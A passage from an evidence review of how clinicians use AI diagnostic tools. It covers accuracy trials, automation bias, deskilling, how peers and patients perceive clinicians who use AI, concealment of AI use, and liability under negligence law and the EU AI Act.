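A written plan is not quite the same as a decision, and a physician may leave out a step she considers obvious. Several members of the team also work for the company that developed the system.

| Trial and measure | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: diagnostic reasoning, median | 74% | 76% | 92% |
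| Everett and colleagues: diagnostic reasoning, mean | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| ALLIANCE: first diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Wang and colleagues: treatment plan, out of 100 | 53 | 66 | about 85 |

Physicians using the tool did not clearly outperform the tool alone in any of these trials. Most of the scores include partial credit, so the checking formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but the pattern is what one would expect if physicians rejected more good suggestions than bad ones.

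*Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports at least one exception. Medical students with a language model were more accurate than both the students without it and the model alone. They took 505 seconds per case, against 287 for the students without the model. In ALLIANCE, run by some of the same researchers, the physicians with AI finished in less than half the time and were no more accurate. Plausibly, people improve on a model's answer only when they put work into it, but the two studies used different cases and models, so comparing them doesn't prove this.

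*Augmentation or erosion?* offers a hypothesis that fits most of these results. A radiologist can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the film, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much the same reasoning as she would to diagnose the patient herself, so she can't easily tell when to accept it.

### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

All the language-model trials above used written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant with 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. A company called Penda Health owns the clinics, and clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most of the patients. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o. It read the officer's notes during the visit and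 showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which contributed 329 assisted patients and only 24 others. Even the adjusted result could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit.

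Experts who reviewed 2,000 records found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan more often in the assisted group. Officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. But *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits at the same clinics, also found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

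Agweyu and colleagues also looked at how officers responded to 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered the assistant's advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 of them, but officers ignored the advice in 232. Even if those 232 included all 42 cases of bad advice, officers ignored acceptable advice in the other 190.

The same team found a similar imbalance in records from 2024, when the clinics had an earlier version of the assistant. Clinicians seem to have passed up far more good advice than bad. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and judged that the assistant had given potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians did not act on it in 48 of those visits (42%). But in 362 visits, they carried on with a potentially harmful plan of their own after the assistant gave helpful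 guidance.

The other 67 cases look like over-reliance, though some may not be. When the team reexamined the advice that reviewers had rated as a major concern, they found that the problem was mostly an omission, such as not flagging a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then gave that treatment was following her own plan. The reviewers also had only the written record, and a clinician who ignored good advice may have known something he hadn't recorded, such as that the patient couldn't afford the test.

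The two studies suggest that the assistant's advice was usually sound and that clinicians often used it poorly. They don't show that patients would do better with the assistant alone, which examined no one and had only the officer's notes to work from.

### Something to check against

A clinician can improve on a tool's output only if she has evidence of her own. In Lebovitz's study of three hospital departments, only the radiologists reading chest CT had enough evidence to work through their disagreements with the tool. The others either accepted its output or dismissed it. According to Hanhart and Zohar, Lebovitz calls this "unengaged augmentation" and considers it no different in effect from automation.

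The radiologists who accepted everything the tool reported corrected nothing and overrode nothing, so under the formula their error rate was the tool's. A radiologist who dismisses everything it reports has the same error rate she would have without it. Either rate might be acceptable, but in both cases the patient gains nothing from having both a radiologist and a tool.

The study covered three departments of one hospital, and they presumably differed in their tools and habits as well as their images. The explanation is still plausible, and a hospital can act on it by showing the radiologist earlier films beside the current one, letting her order another view without asking anyone, and giving her time to look. If the hospital can't offer any of this, as with some photographs of the retina, it would do better to spend the money on testing the tool.

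Errors also differ in how easy they are to check. A radiologist can reject a wrongly marked harmless spot in seconds because she knows where to look, but she will find a cancer the tool has missed only by reading the whole film as if the tool weren't there. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the NHS each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing mark can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer she would otherwise have found.

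### Whose assessment comes first

One possible remedy is for clinicians to reach their own conclusions before seeing the tool's. Everett and colleagues tested whether the order matters by comparing two groups of physicians. In one group, 27 saw the model's assessment before giving their own. In the other, 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the model with the case, and could then revise them.

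The overall scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a gap of about ten points, but not three. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, though the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

There is still reason to follow the advice to read first, although this result seems to contradict it. The model was better at these cases than the physicians were, so being swayed by it usually helped them. Reading first might work better with a weaker tool, or on the cases that a good tool gets wrong.

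The physicians who went first also influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model even though they had told it to disregard that answer.

The trial compared two arrangements in which one party saw the other's answer. It didn't test a more promising arrangement, in which each records an assessment before seeing the other's. Software can easily work this way because it needs only the case details.

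*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, radiologists met to discuss the examination, even if neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement worked better than conventional reading. Because the radiologists don't see the AI's result when they read, its misses can't lead them to overlook the same cancers, but they save no reading time.

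A physician who answers first may still abandon a correct answer, as the study of CORA showed. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the model's assessment, but they fell in 12. If the first answer is recorded, someone can later see that the physician changed it.

### Losing the skill or never acquiring it

All of this assumes that the clinician can still read images well without the tool. The main evidence that she might lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible polyps during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

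*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). According to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the doctors probably weren't keeping the easier patients for the days without it. But the patients may have differed in other ways between the two periods, and the workload may have changed.

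Budzyń and colleagues also analyzed existing records. A prospective trial would provide stronger evidence, because its researchers decide what to compare before they have the results.

The drop may reflect a change in habit rather than a loss of skill. An endoscopist who has got used to the highlights may look less carefully without them. She could break that habit once someone pointed it out, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with years of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like.

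Even if the Polish drop is real, patients may still benefit overall. In two randomised trials, the software raised the detection rate by roughly 9 and 14 points while it was on. If doctors lose 6 points whenever it is off, a centre still finds more adenomas as long as it uses the software in more than 30% to 40% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, warn that such trials may overstate the gain because doctors in the comparison groups may already have got worse through using AI. The Kenyan trial has a related problem. Its clinics had used the assistant for more than a year before the trial began, so many officers in the comparison group had probably used it too, and may have learned from it or come to depend on it.

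Trainees raise a different worry, because they have no skill to lose yet. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials and found that trainees detect more adenomas with AI. This is good for the patients they examine today, but it doesn't show that the trainees are learning to find adenomas without AI.

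A trainee radiologist learns by searching a film, deciding what is there and finding out that she was wrong. If the tool has already drawn a box around the nodule, she doesn't have to search, and she never discovers that she would have missed it. Hanhart and Zohar emphasise that this kind of expertise is mostly perceptual, and that people build it up over very many cases and can't acquire it from a set of rules. After five years with the tool, she may have found far fewer nodules herself than her teachers had at that stage, even if she has seen as many.

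The usual studies of lost skill would not detect this, because they compare a doctor's unaided performance before and after she starts to use AI. A trainee who has always had AI has no earlier performance to compare. Researchers would have to compare her with trainees who learned without AI, who will become harder to find.

How much it matters depends on what the hospital wants from her. If it relies on her to catch the tool's errors, she is the wrong person for the job, even if her results look good while the tool is right. If it has decided to rely on the tool alone, it needs fewer people with her teachers' skill, but it still needs some to read the films when the software is down and to establish the correct answers the hospital uses to test it.

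The tool could also help to teach her. If its boxes stay hidden until she has marked the film, she gets immediate feedback on every case, which few consultants have time to give. She would also have to learn from some of its mistakes, so a teacher should go over the films on which she and the tool disagree.

### What a first reading costs

Clinicians need extra time to record their own reading before seeing the AI's, though perhaps less than they fear. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI's assessment first took 631. Without the six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew from 57 seconds to 92, or about 15%. A radiologist spends far less than ten minutes on a chest X-ray, so the extra step could take up a larger share of her time.

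Whether it is worthwhile for a radiologist to record her own reading first depends mainly on the tool's error rate. Suppose, again for illustration, that this step adds 30 seconds per film and raises the share of the tool's errors that she corrects from 40% to 60%, without changing how often she wrongly overrides the tool. If the tool is wrong on 5% of films, she corrects one more error in every 100 films, which takes 50 extra minutes. If it is wrong on 1%, each additional correction takes more than four hours. A hospital might readily accept that much extra work to find an early lung cancer, but probably not to find a broken toe.

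The benefit in this example is also a guess, because no trial described here has measured how many more errors clinicians catch when they and the tool each read a scan before seeing the other's answer. A hospital with a long backlog would have reason to hesitate before asking for independent readings of every scan, because waiting another week for a result can also harm a patient.

The hospital could start by having the software hide its output on one film in ten, chosen at random, until the radiologist has recorded her reading. This adds about two minutes to an evening of forty films. It gives her regular practice at reading unaided, and over several years the hospital can estimate how many of the tool's errors she corrects and how many of its correct outputs she overrides. The hospital could then add the kinds of film on which the tool is known to do badly, where an unaided first reading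 is most likely to be worth the time. Trainees should read every film before seeing the output, even though they are the slowest, because that is how they learn to read films themselves.

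## How colleagues and patients judge clinicians who use AI

A physician who reads a radiologist's report usually can't tell whether the radiologist studied the film before or after seeing the AI tool's output. The physician probably knows at most that the radiologist uses AI. In several experiments, learning that a clinician used AI lowered people's opinion of that clinician. Colleagues reacted this way too, although on average they considered AI mildly useful.

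### Colleagues' ratings of a physician who uses AI

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins a short description of a physician who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar. Most of the clinicians were physicians, and the rest were mainly nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors in training. Each read one of three versions, assigned at random, with the same patient and drug. One didn't mention AI. In another, the physician used generative AI as the main aid in reaching the decision. In the third, the physician used it only as "an additional level of verification".

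| Average rating | No AI mentioned | AI verifies the decision | AI is the main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Physician's overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |
| Usefulness of generative AI for accuracy (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 4.35 | 4.10 |
| Usefulness of a version customised for Johns Hopkins (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 5.19 | 4.84 |

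Only the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. For clinical skill, the gap between no AI and AI as the main aid is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a change of a few words. Presenting the AI as verification closed just over half of that gap.

After reading about a physician who used AI, the clinicians thought much worse of the physician but no worse of AI. They judged the tool separately from its user, yet still treated using it as evidence about the user's skill.

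The clinicians probably also considered the same drug less suitable for the same patient when AI had helped to choose it. The clinical skill score is the average of two ratings, one for how well the physician managed the patient and one for how appropriate the new drug was. If the drug ratings had stayed the same, the management ratings would have had to fall by 4.3 points on a scale that spans only six, yet the two ratings moved closely together. A drug's suitability doesn't depend on who suggested it, though a clinician with only a short description might take the use of AI as a hint that the physician had overlooked something.

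The contrast between finding AI useful and distrusting a physician who uses it is easy to overstate. The average usefulness rating for ordinary generative AI was 4.30, barely above the midpoint of the scale. The averages also don't show whether the clinicians who found AI useful were the same ones who rated the physician lower, and sceptics may have given most of the lower ratings.

Yang and colleagues suggest that observers credit the tool for a good decision and so give the physician less credit. They also point to research outside medicine in which people who asked for advice looked less competent, even when the advice improved their decisions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no condition in which the physician consulted a colleague or a guideline. The clinicians may have objected to AI, or to a physician needing any help with a decision as routine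 as choosing a diabetes drug. I suspect they would have marked a physician down less for consulting the same software about a baffling fever, but the study didn't test this.

These ratings don't measure anyone's accuracy. The physician was hypothetical, the description left out the software's name and test results, and there were no patient outcomes. The study was also about treatment, not diagnosis. The clinicians were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 at one health system. They answered in August and September 2024, when far fewer American physicians used AI than do now, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

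Colleagues' opinions of a physician matter even when they are mistaken, because patients can seldom judge a specialist themselves and depend on other clinicians to refer them. A physician whose colleagues rate her two points lower may therefore lose patients. Doctors may also hold others to a standard they don't apply to themselves. In the consultation experiment described earlier, they adopted advice labelled as AI about as often as advice labelled as a specialist's.

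### What clinicians want to know about a tool

When clinicians explain in interviews what they would need before trusting a tool, they often mention the person using it. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews held in 2019 with 20 people, mostly geneticists and data scientists, about software that suggests rare genetic diseases from a photograph of a patient's face. One doctor trusted a stethoscope after using one for nearly 40 years, and trusted an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, if whoever recorded it knew where to place the leads and how to calm the child.

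A user's competence can affect a tool's reliability. An accurate ECG machine gives a misleading trace if someone attaches it badly. Similarly, a language model can only work with the symptoms the clinician types in, so a colleague who takes poor histories will get poorer answers than the published tests would suggest. It is therefore reasonable to consider who used a tool when judging its output, which is different from judging clinicians because they used it.

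The interviewees also expected patients to accept the software because they trusted the doctor who used it, and clinicians to accept it as they gained experience and saw evidence that it worked. The expectation about patients was a guess, and only one interviewee spoke for a patient group. Most of the interviewees belonged to a consortium that supports this kind of software.

One data scientist expected clinicians to accept the software's answer when it matched their own view, and thought the interesting cases would be those where it didn't. A clinician may come to trust a tool because it keeps agreeing with her, but if she is often wrong about rare diseases, that agreement is weak evidence that the tool diagnoses them correctly. Geneticists have a better test, since a DNA result can often confirm or refute the software's suggestion.

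The obstetricians and midwives whom Dlugatch and colleagues interviewed wanted to know the software's sensitivity and specificity, how many heart-rate traces the developers had tested it on, and which women those traces came from. They also wanted to look at the research methods and judge for themselves. Most didn't care whether a company or a university had made the software, "as long as it worked". Dlugatch and colleagues conclude that these clinicians were looking for reliability and had little interest in trust in the software as such.

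Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 clinicians for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. A senior cancer nurse said, "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm," and her trust in a tool depended on whether the people running her hospital trusted it. A senior cardiologist wanted proof that a tool worked safely in his own hospital and on its patients. An emergency doctor in his second year was more welcoming, and compared AI that suggests a diagnosis he might have missed to "having a silent supervisor". His reaction is understandable but slightly worrying, because inexperienced clinicians are usually the least able to tell when the AI is wrong.

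The nurse's attitude is sensible if somebody at her hospital has examined the evidence. But people can also end up relying only on each other's trust. A patient may trust the software because his doctor uses it, the doctor because the hospital bought it, and the hospital because other hospitals did. They may all be honest and competent, and still none of them may know how often the software is wrong.

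*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of whom worked in intensive care or emergency departments. Of these clinicians, 79% agreed that understanding a tool's output increases their trust in it, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The same share, 79%, saw over-reliance as a risk to patients, and an emergency physician summed up this attitude as "trust, but verify".

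The first figure shows what would make these clinicians trust a tool, but that may not make the tool deserve trust, since explanations did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice in the experiments described earlier. Trust in the survey also depended on the patient, with 75% saying they would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward but only 44% for a critically ill one. The question didn't imply that the software was less accurate for sicker patients. The clinicians may reasonably have wanted more certainty where a mistake could kill, so a low trust rating can't be read as a low estimate of accuracy.

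### Patients and the public

Patients have less information than colleagues do when they judge a clinician. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, and others stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

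| | No AI mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

All three kinds of AI use lowered every rating, and their effects didn't differ significantly. The effects were small, mostly between a sixth and a third of a standard deviation for ratings of the doctor's qualities and somewhat larger for willingness to make an appointment.

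The column for administration is the most revealing, because a doctor who uses AI for paperwork delegates no medical judgment and may have more time for her patients. Participants still considered her less competent and less empathetic than a doctor whose advertisement didn't mention AI. Worries about misdiagnosis can't explain this, but concern about the privacy of medical records might. People may also have reacted to the mention of AI without thinking much about its purpose, and some may have wondered why a family doctor would advertise it.

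For *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (2025), Chen and Cui surveyed 1,762 American adults in June 2024. They described "Doctor M", who had average experience in treating the respondents' illness, and asked how likely they would be to seek the doctor's help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.63 when the description said Doctor M didn't use AI at all, 0.50 when it didn't mention AI, 0.34 when it said Doctor M used AI moderately and 0.30 when it said Doctor M used AI extensively.

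Almost half of the 0.29 difference between the moderate user and the avowed non-user is extra credit for avoiding AI, and the other 0.16 is a penalty relative to saying nothing about it. The amount of use made little difference, so participants seem to have responded mainly to whether Doctor M used AI at all. They also trusted an AI user less, both as a professional and as a person. The lower trust in the doctor as a person suggests that some participants took AI use as a sign of how much the doctor cared, as well as how much the doctor knew.

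The description gave ChatGPT as its example, which may have made judgments of the doctor harsher. A patient could reasonably be wary of a doctor who puts symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot but have no objection to one who uses a regulator-cleared detection tool. The study can't distinguish between these attitudes.

*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, compared doctors who "use" AI for diagnosis and treatment with doctors who "never" do. The 1,030 American participants rated the AI users as less warm and less competent. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment with an AI user or follow the treatment plan, and more inclined to seek a second opinion. They would travel less far, pay less and wait fewer days to see an AI user. The doctor's age, sex and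 race made little difference. Because the comparison was with doctors who never use AI, the results presumably include some of the extra credit that Chen and Cui found, and overstate what a doctor loses by mentioning AI instead of not mentioning it.

The evidence doesn't suggest that the penalty will fade as people who grew up with AI become the majority of patients. In the 2026 experiment, the penalty was larger among participants under 45 on nearly every measure, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Chen and Cui found much the same aversion at all ages, but a smaller penalty among people who often used AI themselves. That could mean that experience with AI reassures people, or that people who already like AI use it more.

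All these participants were judging a stranger from a few lines of text. Brendan, the patient who has seen Dr Smith for 15 years, knows whether she listens to him and whether her diagnoses have usually been right. If she mentions that she has checked something with AI, that will be one of many things he knows about her. The experiments are probably better evidence of how people choose a new doctor than of what happens between patients and doctors who know each other, so they don't contradict the geneticists' guess that patients would accept a tool from a doctor they already trusted.

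### When the physician judges first

People react differently when they learn how a physician uses AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine being patients in four eye consultations, including a screening visit for diabetic eye disease and an emergency with a detached retina. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in the eye images. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the physician reviewed before deciding.

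In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the physician's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis. Many participants wrote that they feared the physician would rely too much on the suggestion, and some asked that the physician reach a diagnosis before seeing it. A second experiment, with 570 people, tested that idea.

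| How the physician used AI | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the provider | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| Saw highlighted features along with the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Saw highlighted features after an independent assessment | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| Saw a suggested diagnosis along with the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
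| Saw a suggested diagnosis after an independent assessment | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

A diagnosis suggested by AI lowered trust only when the physician saw it from the start. When the physician had judged the images first, trust was at least as high as without any AI. The physician who used AI for highlighting was trusted more than the one who didn't use it, so using AI did not lower trust in general. Willingness to follow the advice varied less, perhaps because every imaginary patient had a worrying result and would have wanted treatment anyway.

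These participants had a better reason for their ratings than those who read the advertisements, because they were considering whether the physician had made up her own mind. That is relevant to whether the image received a second, independent reading. Their preference also matches the common advice to read the image before consulting the AI, although the evidence that this order makes diagnoses more accurate is mixed.

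The participants averaged about 25 years old, and most were employees studying part-time, so they had little in common with the typical glaucoma patient. More than a fifth of the people who started the second experiment failed a question about how the physician had used AI, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Including them hardly changed the results. But if so many people missed this detail while reading for a study, a worried patient in a consulting room may well miss it too. It probably helped that the physician in the description stated an opinion aloud before turning to the AI. A radiologist who reads the images first in another building doesn't get the same credit, because the patient isn't there to hear that opinion.

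The descriptions never revealed whether the AI agreed with the physician. In the Penn State experiment with "Dr. Alex", agreement from a second AI improved the doctor's standing and disagreement lowered it, though Tutella adds that this happened only when participants found the doctor human-like. Together, the two studies pose a problem for physicians, because patients seem to like an independent first opinion, but a physician who forms one will sometimes disagree with the software.

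The Penn State researchers suggest that the doctor in this situation could say that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring with the patient. They also suggest explaining why the AI's result might differ from her diagnosis, for example because its training data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is neither. This explanation is useful if the doctor knows it to be true. If she is only guessing, she would do better to admit that she doesn't know the reason and describe how she will find out. The first suggestion has a similar weakness, since a patient who later learns that the software contradicted the diagnosis may feel that the doctor hid it.

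### What a colleague's use of AI reveals

It can be reasonable to think less of a colleague who uses AI. Suppose half the doctors in a department are strong diagnosticians and half are weak, and that 40% of the strong ones and 60% of the weak ones ask a chatbot about routine cases. Learning that a doctor does this lowers the chance that she is a strong diagnostician from 50% to 40%. But a colleague who dismissed every such doctor as weak would be wrong about two in five of them.

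A doctor's use of AI becomes weaker evidence of poor skill as more doctors adopt it. Suppose half of doctors are strong, and 85% of the strong ones and 90% of the weak ones use a chatbot. Learning that a doctor uses it then lowers the chance that she is strong only from 50% to 49%. If strong doctors adopt good tools sooner, learning that she uses one should raise an observer's opinion of her. All these percentages are invented, and none of the experiments above measured whether weaker clinicians use AI more.

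The inference also depends on the clinician having chosen to use AI. When a hospital runs a nodule detector on every chest X-ray, all of its radiologists use AI, so you can't learn anything about one of them from the fact that she uses it. It may be more informative when a doctor asks for help with a decision most of her colleagues make unaided, as the physician in the diabetes description might have seemed to do. Even then, some doctors look things up because they are careful.

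Even if the physician knew how skilled the radiologist was, the physician still wouldn't know how far to rely on her report. Suppose that, without AI, an excellent radiologist misses 12% of nodules and an average one misses 20%, and that only the average one has an AI detector. The table shows the share of nodules the average radiologist would miss with the detector, assuming that her misses and the detector's are unrelated and that, when she reads independently, she reports every nodule that either of them finds.

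| | Detector misses 10% | Detector misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| She reads every film independently | 2% | 6% |
| She copies the detector | 10% | 30% |

In three of the four cases, the physician's patient is safer with the average radiologist than with the excellent one, though the average radiologist may send more people for unnecessary scans. In the fourth case, the patient is much worse off with her. The physician can't tell which case applies from a radiologist's reputation or her use of AI. He needs to know how the detector performed on films like this one and how the radiologist checks it.

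The Johns Hopkins clinicians also had no evidence of how accurate the physician in the first description was. They still rated that physician, who didn't use AI, almost 6 out of 7 for clinical skill, presumably because they assumed that a doctor who works without help doesn't need any.

A physician could ask the radiologist how the AI detector performed when her hospital tested it, and whether she reads the film before seeing its output. In practice he won't call her about every chest X-ray. The hospital could instead share its test results with everyone who receives the reports, and the reading software could add a line to each report stating whether the radiologist had saved her own reading before the output appeared. If she had to type that line herself, it would probably end up in her template and appear on every report, whether or not it was true.

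Even an automatic line wouldn't show how carefully she looked, because she could save "no nodule" after two seconds to get to the AI's output. A hospital would need to compare her first readings with the correct answers now and then, as it would for a radiologist who works alone.

### Whether clinicians hide their use

These experiments give clinicians a reason not to be open about how they use AI. Doctor M attracts more patients by not mentioning AI than by admitting to moderate use, and more still by claiming never to use it. Among colleagues, a physician who describes AI as a check on her decision gets a better rating than one who admits it was her main aid. A physician who had asked the AI first would therefore be tempted to say she used it only as a check, and her colleagues could not easily find out.

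None of the studies described here tests whether clinicians actually hide their use of AI. Yang and colleagues mention reputation as a possible barrier to adopting it. A physician who fears her colleagues' opinion may avoid AI altogether rather than hide her use of it, and her patients then lose any benefit it would have brought.

Some clinicians have more ordinary reasons for not telling patients that they use AI. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, a 2025 interview study, three ophthalmologists who had used such systems said their patients didn't know about the software because it ran in the background. There is no sign that shame kept them from telling patients.

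Clinicians and developers have also shown some interest in dropping the word "AI". When Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts about intravenous fluids, eight preferred the version that didn't mention AI, though the versions differed in other ways that may explain the preference. One intensive care physician who does AI research thought people were tired of the term. The team developing the software for monitoring labour discussed calling it "decision support", partly because "AI" might make people imagine a machine acting on its own. A plainer name may describe such a tool better, but it may also keep patients who would want to know about the AI from finding out.

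In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, a 2025 interview study, physicians favoured openness with patients, and one family doctor saw no reason to hide her use of a tool that confirmed her suspicions. But people who conceal something at work are unlikely to admit it in an interview, so the interviews are weak evidence that concealment is rare.

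A hospital could check whether its clinicians hide their AI use by asking a random half of them how often they use it in an anonymous questionnaire, and the other half in one with their names on it. If the named half reported clearly less use, some of them would be hiding it. The hospital's records wouldn't be enough, because they don't show what clinicians type into a chatbot on their phones.

Concealment would matter even if every clinician used AI well. Suppose a GP is unsure about a rash and asks a colleague for a second opinion. Each has privately put the same description to the same chatbot, and both adopt its answer. The GP believes two doctors have independently reached the same diagnosis, when they may both be repeating the same mistake. If either had mentioned the chatbot, they would have known to look for other evidence. A hospital also can't test the tools its clinicians use if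 it doesn't know which ones they are.

Patients differ in how much they want to be told about a physician's use of AI. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one man compared his physician to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Some physicians considered disclosure a matter of respect for the patient's autonomy, while others doubted it would help.

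The two men may want different things from the same consultation, but a short explanation could serve both. Beyond whatever the law requires, a doctor could tell the patient that she examined the scan herself and then compared her reading with that of software the hospital has tested on its own patients. If the two readings differed, she could add what she did to settle it. The first man can ignore this, while the second learns how she used the AI. If she did examine the scan first and the hospital has tested the software, saying so takes about ten seconds.

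## Who answers when a tool misleads a clinician

A radiologist who tells a patient that she examined the scan herself is describing roughly what the law already requires. Few laws mention nodule detectors, and her duty to check comes mainly from ordinary negligence law, under which she must take the care that a competent colleague would take.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the test that American and German courts share. The patient must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts used to judge a breach mainly by what doctors customarily did. They now lean towards asking what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

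A radiologist who signs a report without opening the film clearly fails this test. If she reads the film properly but overlooks a nodule that many competent radiologists would also have overlooked, she may not have breached her duty. And even if she was careless, the patient can't show that her carelessness harmed him if no radiologist could have seen the nodule, because a careful reading wouldn't have helped him. The law therefore requires her to read competently but doesn't require her to be right.

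It is much vaguer about how she should use the tool. There is no general rule on whether she must read the film before seeing the boxes, or on how long she should spend on a film with no boxes. A court would look at other radiologists' current practice, which is changing.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in April 2024 that physicians who use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations and should be able to justify following or departing from them. This is advice to the boards, which set their own rules. Texas has gone further, with a law in force since September 2025 that requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates.

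### The AI Act and the FDA

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties of human oversight, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret and override their output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which in a hospital would presumably include enough time to look at the images.

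These duties were to apply to some high-risk systems from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the National Law Review lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The deadline moved partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the postponement covers the part of the Act containing both articles.

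Hospitals may never have to meet these duties for diagnostic tools. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate reform of the medical device rules. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the reform would keep AI devices within the scope of the AI Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could restore some of those later. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the device reform in December. For now, national negligence law and professional rules require a radiologist in Europe to check her detector's output, and Articles 14 and 26 add nothing to that requirement.

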